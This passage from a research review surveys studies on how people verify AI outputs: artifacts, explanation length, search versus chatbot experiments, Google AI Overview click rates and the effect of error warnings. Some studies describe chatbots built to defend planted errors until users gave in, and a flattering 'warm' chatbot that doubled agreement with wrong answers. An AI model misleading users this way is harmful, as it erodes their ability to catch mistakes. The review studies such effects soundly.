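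The false claims scored even better as forum posts, at 2.83, so the AI label is unlikely to be the main cause. Conversation is a plausible cause, but the formats differed in other ways. For example, the forum showed a username that suggested medical expertise, and the article had a photograph.

These studies support criticism of chat replies more than criticism of artifacts. An itinerary in a separate document looks more like an encyclopedia page than a conversation. If the conversational format were the only influence, people would judge the itinerary more carefully there than in a chat window.

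### Long answers and missing knowledge

Finished outputs tend to be long, and length alone can make an answer more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

With the models' ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 59% to 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

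In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically ran from 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones from 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. In the same comparison, people succeeded 54% of the time with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest.

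The researchers controlled the length of the explanations, so they can conclude that length caused the extra confidence. In the model, length lowered p without giving people any better reason to believe the answer. In a real itinerary, length would also raise c, because there would be more to check. But the explanations were far shorter than a typical document, and participants could not respond by checking. Those with short-answer questions had instructions not to look anything up.

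The participants' own knowledge didn't help much either. On multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. In the cases where they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by never overruling it. For these people, checking an answer by thinking harder about it had a very low d.

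Tankelevitch and colleagues argue that evaluating AI output requires people to judge their own abilities as well as the output. Someone's confidence should match how often she is right overall, and it should be higher when she is right than when she is wrong. A traveler who is 70% sure of every judgment and right 70% of the time has the correct overall confidence, but because that confidence never varies, it doesn't help her choose which train times to look up.

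The evidence here again comes from older research or other kinds of AI. In one study of chess players with AI advice, the players' confidence in themselves, but not their confidence in the AI, predicted how much they relied on it. In experiments on reasoning, people accepted answers they were less sure of when a problem took longer, even when they could have said "I don't know". A user halfway through checking a ten-page document might lower her standards in the same way, but that is an extrapolation.

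### What users did when Claude produced an artifact

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (February 2026) reports figures on how people treat finished outputs in real use. It covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026 (a footnote gives the year as 2025). A language model classified whether users showed each of 11 behaviors that Anthropic associates with skillful AI use. Of the 9,830 conversations, 1,209 involved an artifact.

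| User behavior | Difference when the conversation involved an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the output | +9.7 |
| Asking the model to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |

Users who received artifacts gave more direction and did less visible evaluation. Anthropic also found a strong link between evaluation and refinement, in which users build on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. Users refined the output in 85.7% of conversations. In those, they were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to identify missing context as in other conversations.

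Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* gives the same gaps as 14.7 percentage points for questioning the reasoning and 17.1 for identifying missing context. Together, the two sets of figures imply that users questioned the reasoning in about 18% of conversations with refinement and 3% of those without. They also imply that users did so in about 13% of conversations with artifacts and 16% of those without, a drop of 3.1 points.

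Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, so the index compares people who kept talking to Claude only with each other. This is a serious gap for studying one-step delivery. A user who asks for an itinerary, receives it and closes the window does not appear in the data, whether they book the trip at once or spend an hour checking it on the railway's website.

The figures also show that an artifact and a lack of further turns are separate factors. Conversations with artifacts contained more refinement, so artifacts can't have reduced questioning only because people stopped refining. If refinement goes with 14.7 percentage points more questioning, then 9.7 points more refinement would predict a rise of about 1.4 points, but Anthropic found a fall of 3.1. A product that adds more turns might therefore still leave people with a polished document that they don't question, since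 many of those turns may only be requests to change its appearance.

Anthropic offers three possible explanations for the fall in evaluation:

- The outputs look polished and functional, so users treat the work as finished.
- Artifacts may involve tasks where factual precision matters less than looks or function, such as designing an interface.
- Users may evaluate artifacts where Anthropic can't see it, by running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague.

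We can't tell from the data which of these explanations is right, because Anthropic classified conversations by whether they involved an artifact, which includes an ugly spreadsheet but not a beautifully formatted chat reply. The third explanation is especially plausible for code, because running a program is often a better test than asking the model to justify it. It is less plausible for the Lisbon itinerary, which the traveler can't try out until she is there.

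All of these findings are correlational, as Anthropic acknowledges. Task difficulty could also explain the link with refinement, since a difficult problem gives people more reason both to keep refining and to question the answer. Users who silently check facts against their own knowledge would appear in the figures as not having checked.

### An AI answer compared with ordinary search

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence on what people do with a ready answer. In the experiment, 90 people each made five choices between two SUVs for use as a delivery vehicle. The better one had more cargo space with the seats folded down, relative to its length. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an ordinary search engine, which returned links, or a tool running GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences.

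Relying on the AI was a good decision for the first four questions, which were easy for it. People with the AI tool chose correctly about 95% of the time and those with the search engine about 92%, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the whole experiment, the AI users took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for the search users. The AI users also enjoyed the experience more, rating it 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for search.

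For the fifth, the researchers picked a vehicle that GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong, because it gave the cargo space with the seats up. Only 47% of the people using the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using search. Their accuracy depended on how they happened to phrase their questions:

| Queries on the fifth choice | People using the AI tool | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 7 |
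| Two | 10 | 6 |
| Four or more | 11 | 11 |

The people who asked more questions were not catching errors. Those who asked four or more had received only correct information, and nobody who received a wrong figure asked about it again. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the wrong figure was abnormally small. Afterwards, users of the AI tool rated its reliability about as highly as the others rated the search engine's, and apparently had not learned anything from the error they received.

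The experiment shows that the choice of tool caused the difference in accuracy, but the tools differed in more than how finished their answers were. The search engine often led people to comparison pages with the right figures, while the AI tool gave many users a wrong one. Part of the gap between 93% and 47% is therefore due to worse information rather than less checking. The AI tool also provided no source links, and some participants complained that this made its answers hard to verify. To test the effect of one-step delivery itself, researchers would need to give two groups the same wrong figure, one group in a finished recommendation and the other in a comparison they build step by step.

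In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues kept the AI's text the same and changed only the color of the measurements. They recruited 120 people and used GPT-3, an older model that outputs the probability it assigned to each word or number. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red measurements, plus the more probable ones in green.

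On the question where the AI was likely to be wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colors. Many of the people who saw the colors asked again. Among participants whose first query requested the full comparison, the number who followed up was:

| Group | When the AI was likely to be right | When it was likely to be wrong |
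|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Either kind of highlighting | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

These results are evidence about verification as well as reliance, and the effect of highlighting on accuracy is causal. The red marks appear to have made people think a particular number was more likely to be wrong, so they focused their checking where it was likely to find an error. Ratings of the tool's reliability did not differ significantly between the groups, which suggests that people can become more suspicious of one figure without trusting the whole tool less.

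The experiment's conditions favored highlighting, however. The researchers gave the AI the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult question, so a follow-up was very likely to produce the right answer. In everyday use, an assistant may repeat its mistake when someone asks again. The highlights also tended to fall on the wrong figures, which would not happen if a model assigned high confidence to its errors. Even under these conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw highlighting made the wrong choice.

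## How often people check AI outputs

Most survey respondents say they check AI answers at least sometimes, but in everyday web searches people almost never open the sources an AI summary cites. Both can be true because the survey figure is the share of people who ever check, while the click figure is the share of individual answers for which someone opens a source.

### What people say they do

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report on a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. The sample matched the national population on age, gender, race, region and income. Of those surveyed, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely, and 2% said never. People who used AI were about as aware of mistakes as people who didn't, so not knowing about errors is unlikely to be the main reason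 users skip checks.

The researchers also asked an open-ended question about whether people check AI results, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 28% who simply said yes and 13% who said they always check. Another 24% said they check rarely or not at all.

The 75% probably overstates how many people verify answers. Only 25% of the 890 respondents described comparing the output with other sources, such as a search engine or a human expert. Others may have done so without mentioning it, but some used "checking" to mean something else, such as rereading the text for grammar and tone. The order of the questions may also have raised the figure. Respondents had just said how often AI makes mistakes and rated how often five kinds of mistake occur, which may have made it slightly embarrassing to say they don't check.

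Some people said they checked because they had caught the AI inventing references, were responsible for the work, or feared looking stupid. At least one had an employer who required it. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues worry that these people will miss errors that look plausible. For example, the Lisbon traveler looked up the 22:40 train because it sounded late, but she probably wouldn't have checked a nonexistent 20:10 train.

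Those who didn't check mostly said their tasks were unimportant, they trusted the AI, or checking defeated the purpose of a tool they used to save time. One trusted it "because it has access to the entire internet". These answers match the small loss, low chance of error and high effort of checking in the simple model. Some had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the AI. Stopping is sensible if their checks found few errors, but risky if they only remember the errors they happened to notice.

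Kelley and colleagues found little earlier research on how people check AI output in ordinary use. One exception is a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, in which knowledge workers described checking information against the sources the AI cited or against independent ones. They also said that lack of time limited how critically they could think at work. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* notes that frequent AI users in that survey reported a drop in mental effort. According to *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), the survey results suggest that people may disengage from critical thinking when they are highly confident in the AI or have little confidence in their own knowledge of the subject.

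The result for people with low self-confidence is worrying because someone who knows little about a subject has more reason to consult another source. But the result is a correlation between self-reports, and critical thinking covers more than verification. A worker who thinks less hard about a memo because AI wrote the first draft may still check every figure in it.

### The wording people liked

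Kelley and colleagues also tested reactions to the notices that appear beside AI output. Respondents read sample notices and highlighted words as positive if they liked them or found them helpful, and as negative if they disliked them or found them unhelpful. "Verify the results" received about four positive marks for each negative one, while "AI can make mistakes", which appeared in the same notice, received about 1.5.

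The paper therefore advises companies to give clear advice about checking instead of repeating vague warnings to people who already know that AI makes mistakes. Some respondents wanted more detail than "verify" provides. One wanted to know "how they want us to double check", and another asked for suggestions for doing it quickly and easily.

Three of the five authors work at Google, which makes the Gemini assistant and puts AI summaries in its search results. The other two work at the Ad Council Research Institute. Google's interest is relevant to the paper's advice that companies repeat their warnings less often, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

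A larger problem is that respondents liked "Verify the results", but the exercise did not measure whether anyone who read it then verified anything. Respondents also liked "constantly improving" and "getting more accurate", and the paper recommends telling users about such improvements. Someone who reads that a tool keeps getting more accurate might reasonably check it less.

### What people did when researchers logged their searches

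Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what people did with a chatbot's answers when they could easily look elsewhere. Their 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions with four options. The chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was right for three questions and wrong for three, in random order. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot's wrong answer was a species of mosquito, which kills by spreading disease and doesn't eat people.

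A "Web Search" button opened Google's results for the question, and participants could use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the address of each page they visited.

| Action | Never did it in six questions | Did not do it on a given question |
|---|---|---|
| Opened any other page | 28% | 36–38% |
| Opened a page that was not an AI tool or AI summary | 32% | 44–46% |
| Opened another AI tool or an AI search summary | 59% | 75–82% |
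| Sent the chatbot a message | 60% | 76–79% |
| Any of the above | 13% | 27–31% |

On any one question, more than 60% of people opened another page, but most people were consistent across questions. Of the 199 people, 82 opened a page unrelated to AI on all six questions, 63 did so on none, and the other 54 did so on some.

The chatbot's own links made up just 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited, even though it was instructed to always provide sources. Participants who wanted to check mostly ran a new search. Most participants did check, so a company that counted only clicks on its chatbot's citations would have wrongly concluded that almost nobody did.

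The checking did not rescue many wrong answers. The baselines of the researchers' regression models allow a rough estimate for a typical participant who used the standard chatbot and first saw it give a wrong answer:

| | Chose the chatbot's answer | Chose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot right | 70% | 70% |
| Chatbot wrong | 44% | 23% |

When the chatbot was wrong, such a person did no better than guessing among the four options, and chose a wrong answer different from the chatbot's about a third of the time. These estimates have wide margins of error and are not raw percentages.

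Opening more non-AI pages was not associated with higher accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants started from the chatbot's answer and stopped looking once they found one source that agreed with it. The choice of questions could also explain the result. The researchers looked for questions on which sources conflict and took the wrong options from common but misleading search results, so participants could easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot's mistake. Checking would probably have helped more on questions with one obvious authoritative source.

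People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall. But people were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more of these tools than they usually did, so the overall difference may be due to the kind of person who uses several tools.

### Who checked, and which answers

Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people opened another page, so they were not directing their checks toward its errors. They opened non-AI pages more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. However, this belief led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones, and it was associated with slightly lower accuracy overall.

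Whether participants checked depended far more on the person than on the question. Participants who trusted chatbots were much less likely to open a non-AI page and more likely to send the chatbot another message. Yazan and colleagues conclude that users' existing attitudes were the main influence on checking. In terms of the simple model, people started with an estimate of the chance of error and hardly changed it from one answer to the next.

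Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the six questions, which weakens this conclusion because some participants may have reported low trust after checking and finding the chatbot's mistakes. Some participants always checked and others never did, which is stronger evidence that checking is a personal habit because it doesn't depend on the trust questionnaire.

The participants' own accounts didn't match this split very well. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, 33 said they always checked, and 51 didn't mention checking. But 82 had opened non-AI pages on every question, and only 54 had done so selectively. The comparison is loose because people could also check with AI tools, but it suggests that many people follow a fixed habit while thinking they choose when to check.

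The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone. Half the participants saw a "warm" version that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" They checked its answers about as often as the other participants did, but when the chatbot was wrong, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high. A design choice can therefore change how much users rely on a chatbot without noticeably changing how often they check its answers.

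The rates of checking are probably higher than in everyday life. Every question came with a search button, participants earned a small reward for accuracy, and they knew an extension was tracking them. Yazan and colleagues believe the extension also deterred most people, since many abandoned the survey after the introduction. But some participants may have searched in a separate browser window to avoid the tracking, which would make the recorded rates too low.

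### Asking the same chatbot again

Some people check an answer by questioning the chatbot that gave it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how this can fail in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They planted 11 errors in a chatbot's account of an article and 20 in its advice about a trip to Copenhagen, gave participants 15 minutes for each task, and counted how many errors remained in participants' work.

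They did not report how many people checked, but they found that clicking, scrolling and typing patterns differed between people who kept more errors and those who kept fewer. In the trip task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, while others did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. People who kept few errors also tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot.

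In a quiz about which items would help someone survive on the moon or in a desert, nine people paused for a long time and then wrote to the chatbot, apparently because they doubted its ranking. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" All nine were in the group that relied heavily on the chatbot's wrong answers. One participant said they had told the chatbot why they disagreed, "and it convinced me".

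These people were skeptical and tried to check the output, but they still relied on the error. The experiment made that outcome likely because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to stand by and justify its mistakes. The time limit and the instruction to work with the chatbot also discouraged people from looking elsewhere.

When a chatbot is wrong, contradictions in its responses can help a doubtful user find the right answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants thought aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. When its answer was wrong, they agreed with it in the end nine times and disagreed four times. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had contradicted itself, asked it about individual facts for three more rounds, and reached the correct answer.

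Asking again can therefore expose an error that varies from one reply to the next, but not one that the model repeats every time.

### Clicks from AI search summaries

Google's AI Overviews are short AI-written answers at the top of many search results pages, with links to sources. They provide the largest body of evidence on what people do with a ready answer outside experiments.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to let an app track them in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of them produced an AI summary.

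| Next action | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People rarely clicked the links, even though most summaries cited at least three sources. The figures are approximate because Pew Research Center reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and the results may have changed by then. It also recorded only the first three sources in each summary.

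People might click less on pages with summaries because of the kinds of searches that produce them. Long searches and questions produce summaries more often, and a person who asks a simple factual question may not want to visit a website anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the Pew data to account for the length and form of each search and each person's habits. The differences remained, but the researchers make no causal claim because the study was observational.

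A randomized experiment has since shown that the summaries reduce clicks. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited people in the United States in January 2026 and followed each for two weeks. A browser extension removed AI Overviews for 374 participants, moving the other results up to fill the gap, and left Google unchanged for another 396. More than 95% of both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

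About 42% of searches would normally have produced a summary. On those searches:

| | Summary shown | Summary removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that would not have produced a summary, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. In a later ProMarket article, the researchers reported a 39.8% reduction in clicks, compared with 38% in their April draft.

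The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page. Removing those raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while removing summaries lower down had no effect. People may stop at the first complete answer they see, but Google decides where a summary appears, so the position itself may not explain the difference. Removing the summaries did not change how satisfied people were with their searches.

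This experiment comes close to the comparison that critics of one-step delivery need, because it tested the same service with and without a ready answer. But it measured clicks rather than checks. If the Lisbon traveler searches for the last Sunday train and sees no summary, she opens the railway's website to find the time. If a summary gives her the time and she stops there, she makes one fewer click, but she hasn't skipped a check she would otherwise have made. She has, however, missed the original source, which would have made checking the AI's version unnecessary.

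For the same reason, the 1% click rate in the Pew data doesn't measure how often people verified AI summaries. Some people who clicked wanted more detail and had no doubts about the summary. Others may have verified a summary by clicking an ordinary result or searching again, which Pew counted separately.

People open sources more often when they are trying to answer a question correctly. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier question-answering experiment in which participants clicked at least one of the AI's sources 22% to 28% of the time. In their own study, 208 people judged an AI's fact-checks and could open boxes of evidence in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly said this evidence was the most useful information they had, which suggests that people will look at sources more readily when it takes little effort.

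### Why the figures differ

| What counted as checking | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that one checks at least sometimes | US survey | 75% of people |
| Describing a comparison with other sources | Same survey | 25% of people |
| Opening any other page | Paid quiz with a search button | 62–64% on each question |
| Opening a source the AI cited | Earlier question-answering experiment | 22–28% of the time |
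| Clicking a source in an AI summary | Ordinary Google searches | 1% of visits |

Much of the gap between the first and last rows arises because one is a share of people and the other is a share of answers. Suppose 13% of users check every answer, another 62% check one answer in ten, and the rest never check. A survey would correctly find that 75% of users check at least sometimes, but if everyone used AI equally often, only about 19% of answers would be checked.

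Self-reports add further error because people may forget answers they accepted without thinking, or may want to seem careful. Blanchard and colleagues warn that research on AI advice often uses self-reports instead of measuring behavior. They recommend recording actions such as consulting a source or revising an answer.

How often people check also depends on the stakes. Many Google searches are about things like a film's running time or the spelling of a name, where a wrong answer does almost no harm and skipping the check is reasonable. Participants in an experiment have a task to complete and may earn money for accuracy, and a professional may lose a client over a mistake. None of these studies measured how often the same people check trivial and important answers, so a low average rate of checking could come from sensible choices or from carelessness.

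Some checking also leaves no trace in click data. A doctor who reads an AI summary of a familiar drug may compare every sentence with what she already knows, without opening a page or typing. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents described checking this way and said they looked things up only when unsure they knew enough to judge. In Liu and colleagues' summarizing task, people could catch the errors by reading the article in front of them. But checking from memory works only for people who know the subject, and in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, participants who overruled a model on their own judgment were wrong more often than right.

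Finally, people check outputs in places researchers can't see. The traveler might ask for an itinerary on her laptop, look up the train on her phone and ask a friend in Lisbon about the museum. Pew Research Center followed people only on devices they had agreed to let it track, and Anthropic's AI Fluency Index covers only what users typed to Claude. In both datasets, she would appear to have accepted the whole itinerary.

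## What general warnings do to belief, reliance and checking

A general warning asks people to check what they read, but researchers have rarely tested whether it makes them check more often. They have mostly measured whether a warning makes an answer less believable or makes people less likely to follow the AI's advice. The results are mixed and depend a lot on the wording and the task.

The best-studied warning is ChatGPT's: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." An earlier version, from September 2023, mentioned inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The newer one tells readers to check, but doesn't specify what kinds of error to look for, what information is important or how to check it. People ordinarily see such a warning in small type near the answer, but most of the experiments showed it more prominently, such as on its own screen, which should make an effect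 easier to find.

### Whether people believe the answer

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a sentence modeled on the 2023 version: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." They had GPT-3.5 give a true, a subtly false and a blatantly false answer to general questions. For the color of the sun viewed from space, the answers were white, pale violet and neon green (according to "recent revelations"). Each of the 419 participants rated 18 answers, six of each kind, and about half of the participants saw the warning beside every answer.

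| Kind of answer | Accuracy rating without the warning (1–5) | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning worked as it should, lowering people's belief in the false answers but not in the true ones. The effect was small, though. By the researchers' count, people detected 25% of the subtle falsehoods without the warning and 32% with it.

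The warning lowered the ratings of only the false answers, even though the same words appeared beside every answer. This is probably because people already had some doubts about a violet sun, and the warning encouraged them to take those doubts seriously. If so, it would help less with errors that raise no doubts, such as a plausible but wrong train time in the Lisbon itinerary.

The participants also had the unusual task of rating accuracy 18 times in a row, whereas someone planning a holiday is thinking about the holiday. The change in belief only partly carried over into behavior. Participants who saw the warning clicked "dislike" on false answers more often, but they liked and shared them about as often as the other participants did.

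Other researchers found no such effect on belief. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on how people perceive scientific texts by AI. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference compared with no disclaimer. Disclaimers that described AI's strengths raised the texts' credibility. Disclaimers that described its limitations also raised it, which is the opposite of what a company would want from a warning. Perhaps a source that admits its limits seems more honest, but credibility ratings alone can't show whether that was the reason.

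Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, used ChatGPT's current warning word for word. In their first experiment, 603 Americans each read one article. Most read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics that the researchers had obtained from ChatGPT, and a control group read about a retiring radio host. One group saw ChatGPT's warning after the economics article. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated how much they agreed with statements such as the claim that tax cuts for high earners would ultimately benefit all of society.

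The warning did not significantly change people's agreement with these statements or their general trust in AI. The evidence for no effect was stronger for agreement, where the data were almost six times as likely if the warning had no effect as if it had one. For trust, the ratio was only about 1.6, so the warning may have lowered trust slightly.

Another group first read a longer message, 174 words explaining that AI can repeat human biases and make false claims. They trusted AI less, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who hadn't read the explanation. A second experiment, with 620 people and a 301-word passage, had the same result. So people can become more skeptical of AI in general and still be influenced by a particular AI article. Spearing and colleagues suggest that their participants didn't know enough economics to find the flaws.

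In the second experiment, some people instead read a 77-word note after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarized the main criticisms of trickle-down economics. The note reduced the article's influence. Together, the note and the long passage about AI brought agreement down to roughly the level among people who had never read the misleading arguments. But a company can't attach such a note to every answer, because someone has to find the errors first.

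### Whether medical students changed their diagnosis

Spearing and colleagues call their outcome "misinformation reliance", but their participants only gave opinions and made no decisions. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the same warning on decisions. They had 186 fourth-year medical students read three cases and choose between two diagnoses for each. The students then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that always contradicted their choice and gave reasons for the other diagnosis. Half the students saw the warning displayed prominently with this feedback, and all 186 could then change their answers.

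Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it. The estimated odds of a change were 9% higher with the warning (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). Applied to the 15.3% rate, that interval corresponds very roughly to rates between 8% and 32% with the warning. The trial could therefore easily have missed an effect that halved or doubled the number of changes, although the paper's title says that the warnings "fail".

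Kıyak and colleagues explain the result as a floor effect. The students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it further. To measure this, they used the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first answer toward the advice:

> weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 600 beans, is advised that it holds 800 and settles on 650, the weight given to the advice is 50/200 = 0.25. With only two diagnoses to choose from, the weight is 0 for a student who keeps the original diagnosis and 1 for a student who switches, so the average weight is the share of diagnoses that were changed. It was 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking.

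The floor effect is plausible, but low trust in ChatGPT isn't the only possible cause. The students had already committed to a diagnosis, and people may hold on to a first answer no matter who disagrees with it. The trial had no group that received the same feedback from a human doctor. Such a group would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The trial also doesn't show whether the warning improved students' judgment. The researchers wrote each case to include signs of both diagnoses, so it was unclear whether students who switched were making a mistake. They also didn't measure whether students looked anything up. The only hint of extra thought is that, among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those without it. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance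 (p = 0.059).

### A warning compared with two other designs

To find out whether a warning improves judgment, researchers need some advice that is right and some that is wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people both kinds. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar and jellybeans in another. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice came in one of four versions, which the researchers assigned at random:

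- a plain recommendation with an explanation
- the same text followed by a warning that began "Remember to verify this information"
- the same text with red highlighting on words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability
- an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the recommendation themselves

Bo and colleagues looked only at cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer, because someone who already agrees with the advice doesn't have to choose between it and their own judgment. They then calculated three figures:

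> RLR = good advice followed / all good advice
>
> RSR = bad advice rejected / all bad advice
>
> ARR = RLR / (1 − RSR)

RLR stands for relative LLM reliance, RSR for relative self-reliance, and ARR for appropriate reliance ratio. ARR is the share of good advice a person follows divided by the share of bad advice they follow.

Suppose a woman receives ten good and ten bad pieces of advice, and follows seven of the good ones and five of the bad ones. Her RLR is 0.7, her RSR is 0.5, and her ARR is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. An ARR of 1 would mean she followed bad advice as readily as good.

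The ratio alone can mislead. If a warning makes her so wary that she follows only two good pieces of advice and one bad one, her ratio rises to 2, but she makes 11 correct decisions (two good pieces followed and nine bad ones rejected), down from 12. The table therefore gives both shares as well as the ratio. For the jars, advice counts as followed if the person moved more than halfway toward it.

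| Version | Logic: good advice followed | Logic: bad advice followed | Logic: ratio | Jars: good advice followed | Jars: bad advice followed | Jars: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 80% | 61% | 1.32 |
| Warning | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 74% | 53% | 1.38 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 80% | 58% | 1.37 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 45% | 45% | 1.01 |

On the logic questions, only the warning raised the ratio by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.04). People who saw it followed bad advice less often and, if anything, followed good advice slightly more often. Highlighting and the implicit answer reduced how often people followed bad advice at least as much, but they also seemed to reduce how often people followed good advice, though that second drop could be due to chance.

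The warning's advantage did not carry over to the jars, where no design improved the ratio significantly. People who saw the warning moved less toward the advice on average, which suggests general caution rather than better judgment. The implicit answer did worst because people had to finish a calculation to find out what GPT-4o recommended, and many apparently decided it wasn't worth the trouble. When Bo and colleagues counted any movement toward the advice as following it, people followed 67% of the good advice in this version and 91% in the plain one.

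People who saw the warning spent about as long on the advice as people who saw the plain version, whereas the implicit answer nearly doubled the relative time on the jars. On the logic questions, only the warning led people to gain less confidence when they followed bad advice than when they followed good advice. All three designs made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

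The logic result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The researchers made 36 comparisons of this kind across the two tasks, and about two would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by luck. The warning also didn't significantly raise the number of correct final answers. Across all versions, people got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% with the advice. They would have got 62% right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and GPT-4o's.

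Two features of the experiment also limit how far its results apply to one-step products. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so someone who read "Remember to verify this information" could only think again. Participants had also settled on their own answers before they saw the advice. The researchers acknowledge that answering first may make people think harder, and that many users will skip this step. The Lisbon traveler, for example, has no itinerary of her own to compare with the assistant's when she reads a warning to verify it.

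### Errors that people can see for themselves

The best evidence in favor of a general warning comes from a task in which checking was easy. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to use a simple rule to diagnose a made-up disease from pictures of tissue samples. In one version, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. A simulated AI labeled each sample positive or negative, and it always mislabeled those with 60% dark and 40% light cells.

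In their second experiment, 198 people read before the task that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Half of them also read a warning that AI can be biased and give wrong advice. On samples that the AI mislabeled, the warned group made errors about 17% of the time, compared with about 30% for the others. The researchers then switched the AI off and had everyone continue alone. On the same kind of sample, the warned group's error rate was about 14% and the other group's was about 28%, so people had picked up the AI's mistake and kept making it, but the warning reduced this effect. When the AI was right, the two groups did about equally well.

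The effect was weaker in a repeat of the experiment with 243 people, some of whom worked without AI throughout. While the AI was on, the error rates were 32% with the warning and 35% without it. After the AI was turned off, the rates were 15% and 24%. People who had AI help, even those who had read the warning, made more errors than those who worked alone.

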